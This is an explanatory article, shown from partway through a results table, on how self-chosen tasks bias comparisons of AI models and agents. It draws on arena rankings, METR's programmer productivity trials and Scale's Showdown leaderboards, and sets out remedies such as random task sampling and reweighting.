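|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,167 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,140 | 2 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1,092 | 3 | 2 |
| Operator | 1,064 | 4 | 4 |
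| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,023 | 5 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues describe "striking ranking reversals" relative to benchmarks, but by these scores only two neighbouring agents changed places. A chart in the same paper shows a larger reversal, with Operator third and UI-TARS-1.5 fourth in the arena, but this contradicts the scores. The reversals are clearer on two web-task benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 placed ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both, but Claude beat them in the arena.

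CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, also did worse with users. Its 60.1% on a revised version of OSWorld was reportedly a record, but it came fifth in the arena, based on only 110 votes. It was competitive on technical jobs such as debugging, but on everyday tasks it often tried to write code when clicking would have worked better. The interface may also have lowered its rank, because the recordings showed the screen but not the code CoAct-1 ran, so users couldn't see why it had failed.

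To isolate the effect of the tasks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 of their users' tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, and people checked the sorting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in both groups, but the order below it changed, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's. The interface and the way of judging were the same for both groups, which suggests that the tasks changed the order. However, the win rates are imprecise. If the tasks were evenly divided and the seven agents in this analysis appeared equally often, each agent would have had about 143 contests per group, giving its win rate a margin of error of roughly 8 points.

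Users also valued things that OSWorld doesn't measure. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Some agents that didn't finish the task still won because they had made sensible progress or corrected their own mistakes. An agent could therefore rank higher in the arena than on OSWorld even if both used the same tasks.

It isn't clear that the arena's tasks represent ordinary computer use either. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were paid participants who had to come up with a task and may have invented one they didn't need. The researchers started with 3,418 votes and removed more than a third, including votes on duplicate or unsuitable tasks and on weak agents. These filters seem reasonable, but they also changed the task pool. The agents are also now old. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), reported scores for several newer models are better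 than human scores on the revised OSWorld, so the study is more useful as evidence about task mixes than as a guide to current products.

### Separate rankings for different prompts

A large arena can rank the same models separately for each kind of prompt while keeping the interface constant. Jung and colleagues sorted LMArena's prompts into 53 categories, such as web design, physics and travel, and found that the order of the models varied between categories. They then split the categories into two groups, those whose rankings differed most from the overall ranking and those whose rankings differed least. When they repeated the sorting with different settings, 86% of prompts stayed in the same group.

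That makes it unlikely that the pattern came from one arbitrary way of grouping prompts, but all the groupings used the same votes. With 53 models and 53 categories, a model would have averaged about 97 votes per category, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Some of the variation between categories must therefore be noise, especially for models with similar overall scores.

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict Bradley–Terry scores for each individual prompt rather than for fixed categories. They used these predictions to build a router that sends each prompt to the model people are most likely to prefer, and in January 2025 it reached first place on Chatbot Arena. If one model had been best on every prompt, the router could at most have equalled it. First place therefore suggests that voters prefer different models for different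 prompts, though small differences at the top of a ranking can be due to luck.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, October 2026) includes an experiment that tests ways of calculating a ranking when users and tasks differ. Aiyer and Shao divided 140,000 Arena votes into 30 clusters of similar prompts and fitted separate scores in each. They then chose five models and adjusted the scores so that the models' average usefulness differed by only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because of this adjustment, the experiment isn't evidence of how much real rankings vary between clusters.

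Their work raises a problem that would remain even if the task pool matched the target exactly. A vote shows which answer a user preferred, but not by how much. Suppose A wins 65% of votes on four-fifths of tasks, which corresponds to a lead of about 108 Bradley–Terry points. On the other fifth it wins only 5%, which corresponds to a deficit of about 512 points. A's average win rate and average lead are

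0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 5% = 53%

0.8 × 108 − 0.2 × 512 = −16 points

A wins most votes, but B is more useful on average if the points measure usefulness. Earlier research that Aiyer and Shao cite showed that no number of users can resolve this if each votes only once. The organiser needs the same user to vote repeatedly on the same kind of task to distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

In one experiment, Aiyer and Shao changed the weights of the 30 clusters by up to a factor of five, while keeping each model's average usefulness the same. With the original mix of prompts, their simplest method could recover the correct order from one vote per user and task, given enough users. With the least favourable mix, it needed 96 votes per user and task, while better methods needed between 4 and 16. A change in the mix of tasks can therefore make a ranking much harder to recover even when the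 correct order stays the same.

### Easy questions and ties

Task difficulty also affects how far apart two models appear. If someone asks for the capital of France, almost any model will answer correctly, so a voter has little reason to prefer one answer. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined about 160,000 votes from three arenas, roughly 30% to 40% of them ties. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts rated lowest for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated lowest for subjectivity. If 35% of votes on other prompts were ties, about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts would be.

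The gap between two models' ratings was a much poorer predictor of ties. Ties were about equally common whether the ratings were close or fairly far apart, and only slightly rarer in the tenth of contests with the widest gaps. Many ties therefore seem to reflect easy questions, or questions with one right answer, rather than equally good models.

Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equal. Tang and colleagues tested this by predicting each vote from the earlier ones. When they ignored ties while updating the ratings, their predictions became about 0.5% to 3% more accurate on average, depending on the rating system, with a gain of 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. Removing the same number of votes at random didn't help. These gains are relative, so an accuracy of 46.3% might rise to 47.3%. They were small but appeared in almost every combination of arena and rating system.

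An arena with many easy questions tends to make models look more alike. Suppose model A wins 55% of its contests with model B on hard questions, loses 25% and ties the rest. Counting a tie as half a win, A's win rate is 65%, which is a lead of 108 rating points. On easy questions, each model wins 30% and 40% are ties, so A's win rate is 50%. If half the questions are easy, A's overall win rate is 57.5% and its lead falls to 53 points. A still ranks first, but the arena needs about four times as many votes to show it than it would with only hard questions, and a buyer whose work is mostly hard would underestimate the difference between the models.

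Greetings don't fit this pattern. They are among the easiest prompts, yet only 21% of the contests over them in Jung and colleagues' data ended in a tie, compared with 27.5% of all contests. This may be because a greeting has no single correct answer, so people choose whichever tone they like. GPT-4.1's ratings of difficulty and subjectivity may also differ from users' own.

### When users' own tasks are the right target

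A pool of self-chosen tasks is biased only relative to a target. If the question is which model best serves an arena's users for the things they ask there, the pool is the target and there is nothing to correct. Similarly, someone choosing a model for personal use doesn't need to know how well it handles tax returns if they will never show it one.

Staff at the firm in the example might submit only 60 of the 100 tasks because those are the ones they would normally give to a model. Model A's 51.7% would then be the right figure, and A would be the right purchase. A test on all 100 tasks would give too much weight to work that the model would never do.

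Arena similarly argues for judging agents on the jobs people bring to them, such as software engineering and financial analysis. As agents improve, people give them more varied and complicated work, and a fixed set of tasks can't keep up. Jung and colleagues go further and argue that users should decide how much each kind of prompt counts, since a single ranking imposes one group's priorities on everyone. Reweighting the results can help a buyer whose work differs from the work tested in the arena.

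This defence is strongest when people behave in the trial as they would afterwards. Someone who asks about the letters in "strawberry" is only testing the model. A lawyer who keeps contracts out of a public arena may still want help with them from a secure product. Past experience also affects what people ask for. The firm's staff may have left out the 40 hard tasks because earlier models handled them badly. If model B can do those tasks, staff might start using it for them, and a trial limited to their present habits would miss model B's main advantage.

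The defence also doesn't apply when each model receives different tasks, as happens when users choose the model or give up on tasks with only one of them. The strong model's 66% and the weak model's 80.5% may accurately describe how each performed on the tasks it received, but a firm that moved all its work to the weak model because of those figures would complete fewer tasks than before.

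## METR's trials on tasks that programmers chose

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, began two trials in 2025 in which programmers worked on tasks they chose themselves. Both trials compared work with AI to work without it, so neither shows whether one model is better than another. But METR also asked programmers whether they had kept tasks out of the second trial, and why, which helps show how task choice can bias results.

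### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

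The programmers defined their tasks before the coin toss, so having AI couldn't inflate the result by leading them to split one job into several. But the tasks they listed could still differ from their usual work. Domenic Denicola contributed 19 tasks. He maintains jsdom, a program that imitates much of a web browser. In recent years he had mostly responded to other people's changes to it, but he used the trial to tackle his own backlog. Some participants also noted that their tasks were smaller than usual.

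The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. To allow for differences in difficulty, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

where T is the time a task took, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 otherwise. An increase of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174, because e^0.174 ≈ 1.19. A simple comparison of average times gives an increase of 34%, but the coin toss had happened to send slightly harder tasks to the AI group.

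The slowdown held up under several checks. Programmers reported their own times, but screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown on the same tasks (25% against 24%). Programmers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and AI slowed those who finished everything by 21%. They deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, usually because the task was too hard or no longer mattered, and said these decisions didn't depend on whether they could use AI.

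The trial offers little support for Willison's suspicion that the programmers were still learning to use the tools. He suspected this because fewer than half had used Cursor before, but programmers with and without earlier Cursor experience were slowed by similar amounts. The one participant with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, but a second programmer later told METR that he also had more than 50 hours. Including his tasks reduced the group's gain to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether much longer practice would help.

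Becker and colleagues found more evidence for other explanations of the slowdown. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. AI also seemed to slow them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The result therefore applies to experts working on large, familiar projects, and a novice starting a small program might have worked faster with AI.

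### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. The measurements showed that AI had lengthened the tasks by 19% on average. Outside experts were further off than the programmers, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

The programmers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, and the recordings supported the times they reported for finished tasks. But they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which they never saw. Surveys such as the civil service's question about minutes saved with Copilot rely on the same kind of guess.

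In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, one of the researchers, what caused the error. Rush replied that the trial doesn't fully explain it. Denicola's experience suggests one possibility. Getting an AI agent to write repetitive tests felt like a game, and he enjoyed it more than writing them himself, but he didn't think it was faster. One batch took him 4 hours and 20 minutes, although he had expected one hour. He also misjudged how long tasks would take without AI, so that one example can't show how much time the AI added.

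After the trial, 69% of the programmers continued to use Cursor. Some may have found work less tiring with it, which could make up for tasks taking longer. A firm that judged the tool by continued use would have counted it as a success and missed the slowdown.

### The trial that began in August 2025

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers working on 143 repositories (collections of a project's code). Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The programmers again described each task before METR decided at random whether they could use AI. METR now paid them $50 an hour.

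| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In both groups of the later trial, programmers finished sooner with AI on average, but the confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%. METR published the results in February 2026 and warned that they were an unreliable measure of AI's current effect. It thought the true gain was probably larger, mainly because programmers had avoided working without AI in several ways.

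### Programmers who refused and tasks they withheld

More programmers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, which the trial required. METR therefore concluded that it was missing the people who expected the most from AI. If those people also gain more than average from AI, the result is too low for programmers as a whole.

It is plausible but unproven that the programmers who refused to take part gain more from AI than those who agreed. The first trial shows that programmers can be badly wrong about their average gain. They might still be right about who gains most, but METR has no timings from the people who refused. Some may also have refused because of the lower pay, and they could gain either more or less from AI than those who took part. METR believes that higher expectations of AI mattered more than pay. Since both changed between the trials, it is impossible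 to tell from the number of refusals how much each contributed.

Among the programmers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours alone. This task-selection bias, described in the previous section, is the clearest reason to think the estimate is too low, because programmers withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

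The surveys don't show how many tasks are missing, because a programmer who withheld a single task counts the same as one who withheld dozens. The table shows how the new programmers' 4% reduction would change under different assumptions. The calculation averages proportional changes in time, as METR's equation does, and gives every task equal weight.

| Share of all tasks withheld | AI saves 20% on those tasks | AI saves 50% | AI saves 90% |
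|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| 10% | 6% | 10% | 23% |
| 30% | 9% | 21% | 51% |

METR thought the bias was limited because only a minority of tasks and programmers seemed to be missing. The table supports that view if AI saves a moderate amount of time on the missing tasks. But if most of them are like the programmer's 20-hour example, where AI saves 90% of the time, leaving out even one task in ten would hide most of the gain.

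The tasks that programmers did submit offer a partial test of METR's argument that people withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% overall, by 12% where programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This fits METR's argument, but TFD gave no margins of error and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

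If AI also saved 12% on the withheld tasks, the bias would be small. Even if programmers had withheld 30% of their work, the 4% reduction would rise only to between 6% and 7%. The true gain could be much larger only if the withheld tasks differed considerably from the submitted tasks on which programmers expected AI to help. They may well differ, since programmers presumably withheld the tasks they would have most hated to do without AI.

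TFD also estimated the effect for each programmer, and the largest reduction was 25%. That figure is probably partly due to chance, because it is the highest of many uncertain estimates. In a rough scenario, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that the missing programmers gained about as much as the one with the largest reduction. This gave a 20% reduction. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large gain and didn't present the figure as a best guess. The assumption about tasks also goes well beyond METR's evidence, because half of programmers withholding *some* tasks doesn't mean that half of the tasks are missing.

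### Unfinished work, changed tasks and unreliable times

Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of them. This also probably makes the gain look smaller, provided that people abandon the tasks that turn out to be hardest. Suppose each condition has ten tasks with the same forecast. Without AI, five take one hour and five take three, an average of two hours. AI cuts every time by 10%, to an average of 1.8 hours. If programmers give up on two of the three-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining eight average

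(5 × 1 + 3 × 3)/8 = 1.75 hours

and AI appears to make the work about 3% slower. METR's equation wouldn't correct this, because it adjusts for the difficulty that programmers forecast and these tasks all had the same forecast. If they had abandoned tasks because of boredom or lack of time, regardless of how long each would take, the dropout wouldn't systematically favour either condition.

Programmers also told METR that AI had changed the kinds of task they took on. This makes METR's inference harder to assess, because "the gain" can mean several things. In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) describes a programmer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on code changes. Without AI, each document or change takes an hour. With AI, a change takes half an hour, so the programmer produces four documents and eight changes a day.

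The old day's work of four documents and four changes took eight hours and takes six with AI, a 33% rise in productivity on the old tasks. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a 50% gain. The increase in value lies between these two figures if METR's assumptions hold, including that people know how much AI helps and choose their tasks well. For example, if the value of a day is the square root of the product of documents and changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

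A trial on the new tasks can therefore exaggerate how much AI has raised the value of a programmer's work. METR calls low-value tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". The tasks in METR's trials probably fall somewhere between old and new, since programmers chose them knowing about AI but also knowing they might have to work without it. Adding every withheld task to the trial would give a better estimate of the time AI saves on today's work, but it could overestimate the extra value.

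Timing became unreliable when programmers used several agents at once. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI. With AI, the agent works for an hour while the programmer spends 20 minutes directing it and 40 minutes on something else. A programmer who records the full hour reports no saving, while one who records only the 20 minutes reports a 67% saving. The first method underestimates the saving, and the second could overestimate it if switching between tasks slows the other work. METR noted the problem but did not work out which error was more common.

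Finally, some programmers said that the quality of their work differed between conditions, including how much documentation and how many tests they wrote. The measured time would understate AI's benefit if they used the time it saved to write useful tests, and overstate it if the AI's code was worse. The length of the code can't show which happened. In the first trial, programmers wrote 47% more code with AI relative to the forecast length of their tasks, but this difference could have been due to chance, and longer code can do the same job.

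METR was probably right that its estimate of the time saved was too low. The strongest evidence is the tasks that programmers withheld, and refusals and unfinished tasks probably add to the bias. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion about the value of the work. METR also called the estimate a likely lower bound, but the estimate is uncertain, so a small slowdown among these programmers remains possible.

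### Evidence from work that people gave to AI

METR also tried a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In February 2026, it published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven members of its technical staff who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January. METR used an AI judge to estimate how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. It then divided these estimates by the time each person had spent with the agent, counting every ten-minute period in which they had typed at least one message.

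The work would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person, which is a time saving of 33% to 92% and much larger than in the August trial. But here task selection biases the result upward, the opposite of its effect in August, because the transcripts, like the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot diaries, leave out tasks that people did without AI. METR therefore treats the results as a "soft upper bound" on the staff's overall gain.

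For example, someone might spend four hours a day with Claude Code, working four times as fast, and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. The day's work would have taken

4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours

without AI, so the overall gain is 20/8, or 2.5 times. The gain in value may be smaller still. METR examined eight completed pieces of work by one employee, who would have skipped three and a half of them without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the time the eight would have taken by hand.

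The judge also tended to overestimate. Most of its estimates were higher than the human estimates METR compared them with, though there were only 34 of these. The judge sometimes counted abandoned work as successful, and its estimates were for a general software engineer, who would probably be slower than staff doing tasks they specialise in. The trial and the transcripts cover different people, tools and kinds of work, so their results can't simply be treated as lower and upper limits for the same quantity.

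In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, students and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR would expect the lower figures for value if people use AI for many tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

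Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and others came through staff contacts and social media, so the respondents may be unusually interested in AI. They were also estimating how AI affected their own work, which the first trial's programmers had got wrong. The median respondent recalled AI making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among its 16 programmers, though on different work. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier error and corrected for it, or overcorrected.

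In October 2026, METR's *Featured Research* still highlighted this survey and listed no newer trial with programmers. METR had published other estimates in the meantime. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per person each day as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an overall gain of

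8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

This method avoids the problem of withheld tasks, but it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Kwa used data from the first trial to estimate, very roughly, that programmers wrote 1.83 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If the extra code added nothing useful, the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4-fold and the gain to about 2.1. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

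In November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic after an 11-week investigation inside the company. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on its benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. The difference between 12 and 1.9 therefore doesn't measure how much staff exaggerated. The first trial is stronger evidence of a gap between felt and measured speed because it compared both for the same people and tasks.

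### Trials between two models

A blind trial between two models would have major advantages over METR's design. Programmers would know they could use AI on every task, so the programmer who avoided 20-hour tasks would have less reason to withhold them, and people who refuse to work without AI could take part. Programmers also couldn't avoid a model they disliked, because they wouldn't know in advance which tasks it would get.

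The tasks could still be unrepresentative. Suppose two models each complete 90% of short tasks, but one completes 60% of long tasks and the other 40%. If long tasks make up 30% of a firm's work, the better model completes 81% of all tasks and the other 75%. A trial with METR's original two-hour limit might include only short tasks and show no difference. Splitting a long task into short ones wouldn't necessarily help, because the programmer would then do some of the planning that distinguishes the models.

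Programmers could still abandon assigned tasks, and measuring time would remain a problem. If one model's agent runs for an hour and the other's for ten minutes, programmers are more likely to do something else while they wait for the slower one, so an organiser would need to record both the total time and the time programmers spent on the task.

Programmers might misjudge how much time each model saves. If they overrated both models equally, the errors would cancel in a comparison, but they might overrate the one they enjoy using by more. Denicola's experience suggests that this could happen, and hiding the models' names wouldn't prevent it. Measuring times is therefore safer than asking users which model felt faster.

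METR's two trials also can't be combined into a comparison of early-2025 and late-2025 tools. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the returning programmers in the second. Dividing the two gives

0.82/1.19 ≈ 0.69

which suggests that the newer tools cut the time by 31%. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about 5% to 50%. But the trials probably didn't share a baseline, because only 10 of the original 16 returned, for lower pay, and programmers in the second trial were withholding tasks they didn't want to do alone. Part of the 31% may therefore reflect different people and tasks rather than better tools.

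## Ways to limit bias from task choice

An organiser can take the choice of tasks away from users before a trial, or adjust the results afterwards for missing tasks. After programmers withheld tasks from its second trial, METR listed six alternatives: shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with better pay; records of ordinary work; questionnaires; fixed tasks; tests of AI agents working alone; and assigning people, instead of single tasks, to work with or without AI. METR wanted to measure uplift, but several of these designs would also suit a trial between two models. The table includes them alongside remedies from other kinds of comparison.

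| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing tasks at random from a work log | Users can't pick the tasks | Keeping a complete log | Unlogged work, and refusals after the draw |
| Starting comparisons at random during ordinary use | Users can't pick the moment | Interruptions and a second answer | Users' choice of what to bring, and skipped comparisons |
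| Fixed tasks | Every model gets the same work | Preparing and marking realistic tasks | Doubt about whether the tasks match the buyer's work |
| Assigning people instead of tasks | Users can't avoid a condition on one task | Many more participants | People who refuse, and tasks chosen to suit the assigned model |
| Short, well-paid trials | Fewer refusals and withheld tasks | Pay or staff time | Long tasks and slow learning |
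| Counting every assigned task | Abandoned tasks stay in the result | Following up unfinished work | Uncertainty about how those tasks would have ended |
| Reporting results by task type | Readers can apply their own weights | Enough tasks of each type | Differences within each type |

### Drawing tasks from a work log

Task-selection bias disappears if every task has the same chance of entering the trial. The firm with 100 tasks could number them in its work log and have a computer draw 40 at random. If it draws 20 routine tasks and 20 hard ones separately, the sample will have the same mix as the month's work. Staff then run every task drawn, including those they expect both models to fail.

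Choosing trial tasks from a work log limits bias only if the log is complete. A helpdesk or clinic already gives each case a number, but a law firm may record hours instead of tasks, and people rarely log a two-minute email. Staff also have to use the tasks selected. If someone swaps a confidential contract for an easier one, the bias returns, so the firm should record the contract as refused and not replace it. A log also leaves out work that people don't yet do, such as a report that nobody has had time to write but that a good model would make possible.

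An organiser that has to leave some tasks out can compare them with the ones it kept. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, uses 381 of 1,229 existing tasks. Most of the others lacked information that the benchmark required. Its creators found that the selected tasks were no easier, smaller or more concentrated in a few software projects than the 848 excluded ones. They measured concentration with the formula

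N = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is one project's share of the tasks. A firm could do the same with its departments. If one department supplied half the trial's tasks and five others supplied 10% each, N would be 1/0.30, or about 3.3. The trial would be roughly as varied as one with three equal departments, although six took part. This kind of check can reveal a bias but can't rule one out, because tasks may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

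### Scale's Showdown rankings

Software can also choose when to ask people for a comparison as they work. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, does this in its two Showdown rankings, one for text and one for voice. The voters are Scale's own contributors around the world. They get free access to leading models for their everyday work and are occasionally asked to compare two answers (Gu, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, 2025). Voting is voluntary and unpaid (Bloomberg, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

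Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons between an answer from the model the user was already talking to and one from another model. The models' names stay hidden until the user has voted, and the conversation then continues from the winning answer. In the voice version, users might recognise their usual model by its voice, so Scale changes that voice for the comparison.

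*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale starts a comparison on fewer than 5% of voice prompts. People have already asked their question by then, so they can't invent a puzzle for the comparison or hold back a task they think a model will fail. The text prompts seem closer to ordinary conversation than Arena's. Programming made up 12.4% of them, while programming and AI together made up about 30% of the LMArena prompts that Jung and colleagues analysed. However, the two studies used different categories.

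Scale's filters still affect which tasks count. The voice version leaves out prompts shorter than five seconds and filler such as "okay" or "thanks". That avoids arbitrary votes on trivial prompts, but Gosai and colleagues also found that short prompts tended to expose mishearing, while longer ones exposed weak reasoning. The filter therefore probably removes many of the prompts on which a model that mishears people would do worst. Suppose a model wins 55% of comparisons on longer prompts and would win 40% on short ones. If short prompts make up 30% of use, its overall win rate is

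0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 40% = 50.5%

but the ranking would be based on the 55%.

Users also decide which comparisons to accept. They can decline only before they see the answers, so their choice can depend on the task but not on how good the answers are. Suppose Scale offers comparisons on 500 casual prompts and 500 urgent ones, and users accept 80% of the casual ones and 20% of the urgent ones. Urgent work then makes up a fifth of the votes instead of half. Unlike METR, Scale has the prompts that users skipped, so it could measure this difference and adjust for it.

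Prompts don't all have the same chance of selection either. Scale prioritizes pairs of models that need more votes, then looks for a user who is talking to one of the models in the pair. If people prefer one model for code and another for letters, different pairs will be compared on different kinds of tasks.

Finally, the users and their reasons for using the application may be unusual. In the text version, 88.6% of users had a college degree and the median age was 31. In the voice version, 40% of prompts were chitchat and 33% were open questions, while each kind of technical task made up less than 3%. A hospital would learn little about discharge letters from these results. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a comparison of 28 models by 23,404 paid participants from 22 demographic groups. Recruiting a more balanced group like this would solve only part of the problem,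 because people who match the population in age and politics may still bring tasks that don't match a buyer's work.

*SEAL Showdown* reports that Scale AI tested whether its way of starting comparisons explained GPT-5's surprisingly low rank. The company asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models. In more than 800 comparisons, GPT-5 still lost to 11 of the 12. Two of those losses were narrow enough to be due to chance, but GPT-5 won only 25% to 35% of the time against the other nine. The timing of the comparisons therefore doesn't seem to explain the low rank, though the annotators may have had the same tastes as Scale's usual voters.

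A firm could build a similar system into its own chat tool by randomly selecting one request in 20 and showing two answers to it. For jobs that take an agent half an hour, the firm could assign each session one model at random, as Agent Arena does.

### Fixed tasks, assigned people and better pay

With fixed tasks, the organiser decides what everyone works on, so participants can't withhold tasks. A hospital might draw 40 past cases at random from its records, remove the patients' names and have both models draft a discharge letter for each. It could use the same cases again when a new model appears. But staff have to prepare the records and agree on what counts as an error, and a doctor who never met the patient may miss an omission that the patient's own doctor would notice. If the cases leak, developers may also train on them.

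When a trial assigns people to conditions, each person uses one model, or no AI, throughout. Because they know which condition they will get, they can't avoid the other one by withholding a particular task. METR expects this design to reduce the withholding of tasks but to make more people refuse to take part, since some would have to give up AI entirely. Refusals would matter less in a trial between two models. However, people who learn what their model is good at may start choosing tasks to suit it, so they should list their work before they are assigned.

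METR also notes that this design is less able to detect an effect. People differ in speed and skill, and these differences no longer cancel if each person works in only one condition. If there are n tasks, m of them from each person, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person, the trial is worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. METR's second trial had about 800 tasks from 57 people, or 14 each. If ρ were 0.2, assigning people instead of tasks would make those 800 tasks worth only about 220.

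Large companies can make up for this by enrolling many people. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomised trial with 4,867 programmers at three companies, in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average. Two good models would probably differ by much less than AI and no AI, so a trial comparing them might need even more people. A small firm could have all its staff use each model for two weeks, in random order. This cancels most differences between people, though habits formed with the first model may carry over to the second.

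Short, intensive trials with better pay could persuade people to submit tasks they would otherwise withhold. Paying 57 programmers for one 40-hour week would cost $342,000 at METR's original rate of $150 an hour, or $114,000 at its later rate of $50. A short trial also leaves less time for people to drop out or for the model to change, but it can't include a project that takes a month. A firm may not need to pay extra if it counts the trial as working time and lets staff report bad results without worrying about their manager's reaction.

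The other methods on METR's list avoid asking anyone to work without AI. Records of ordinary work are plentiful, but they don't show how the same person would have worked without the tool. Epoch AI acknowledges in its analysis of engineers' output that without AI, the engineers would have built less or something different, so its estimate is an upper bound on the time saved. With questionnaires, people have to imagine how they would have worked without AI, which METR's first participants did badly. Tests of agents working alone remove users' choices, but they also prevent users from spotting and correcting mistakes.

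### Counting every assigned task

Random assignment makes two groups of tasks comparable only if the organiser keeps every task in the analysis. The standard checklist for judging randomised trials therefore covers missing results and departures from the assigned condition separately. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) applies this checklist to studies of programming.

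In the earlier example of two equally good models, the slow one seemed to beat the fast one by 77% to 70% because the organiser left out 50 hard tasks that its users had abandoned. If the organiser counts those tasks as unfinished, the slow model completes 115 of 200, or 57.5%.

The lower figure, 57.5%, is right for a firm that wants to know how much work gets done, because its staff would also lose patience after the purchase. But it understates what the model could do if people waited. If all 50 abandoned tasks had succeeded, the rate would have been 82.5%, so the organiser can report a range between these two figures. Running a random sample of the abandoned tasks to the end would narrow that range.

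The same rule applies when someone switches models. If a member of staff gives up on model A and finishes the task with B, the task still counts towards A's group. This keeps the groups comparable but makes the models look more alike. Suppose A would complete 70% of tasks and B 60%, and a fifth of the people in each group switch to the other model from the start. A's group completes 68% and B's completes 62%, so the 10-point difference shrinks to 6. The organiser should publish the number of switches with the result.

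### Reweighting the firm's trial

If a trial is already over, the organiser can still adjust for the types of task that are under-represented. In the firm's trial, model A won 55% of the 50 routine tasks and 35% of the 10 hard ones that staff submitted, or 51.7% overall. Since hard tasks made up half of the month's work, the firm can give each type half the weight:

0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 35% = 45%

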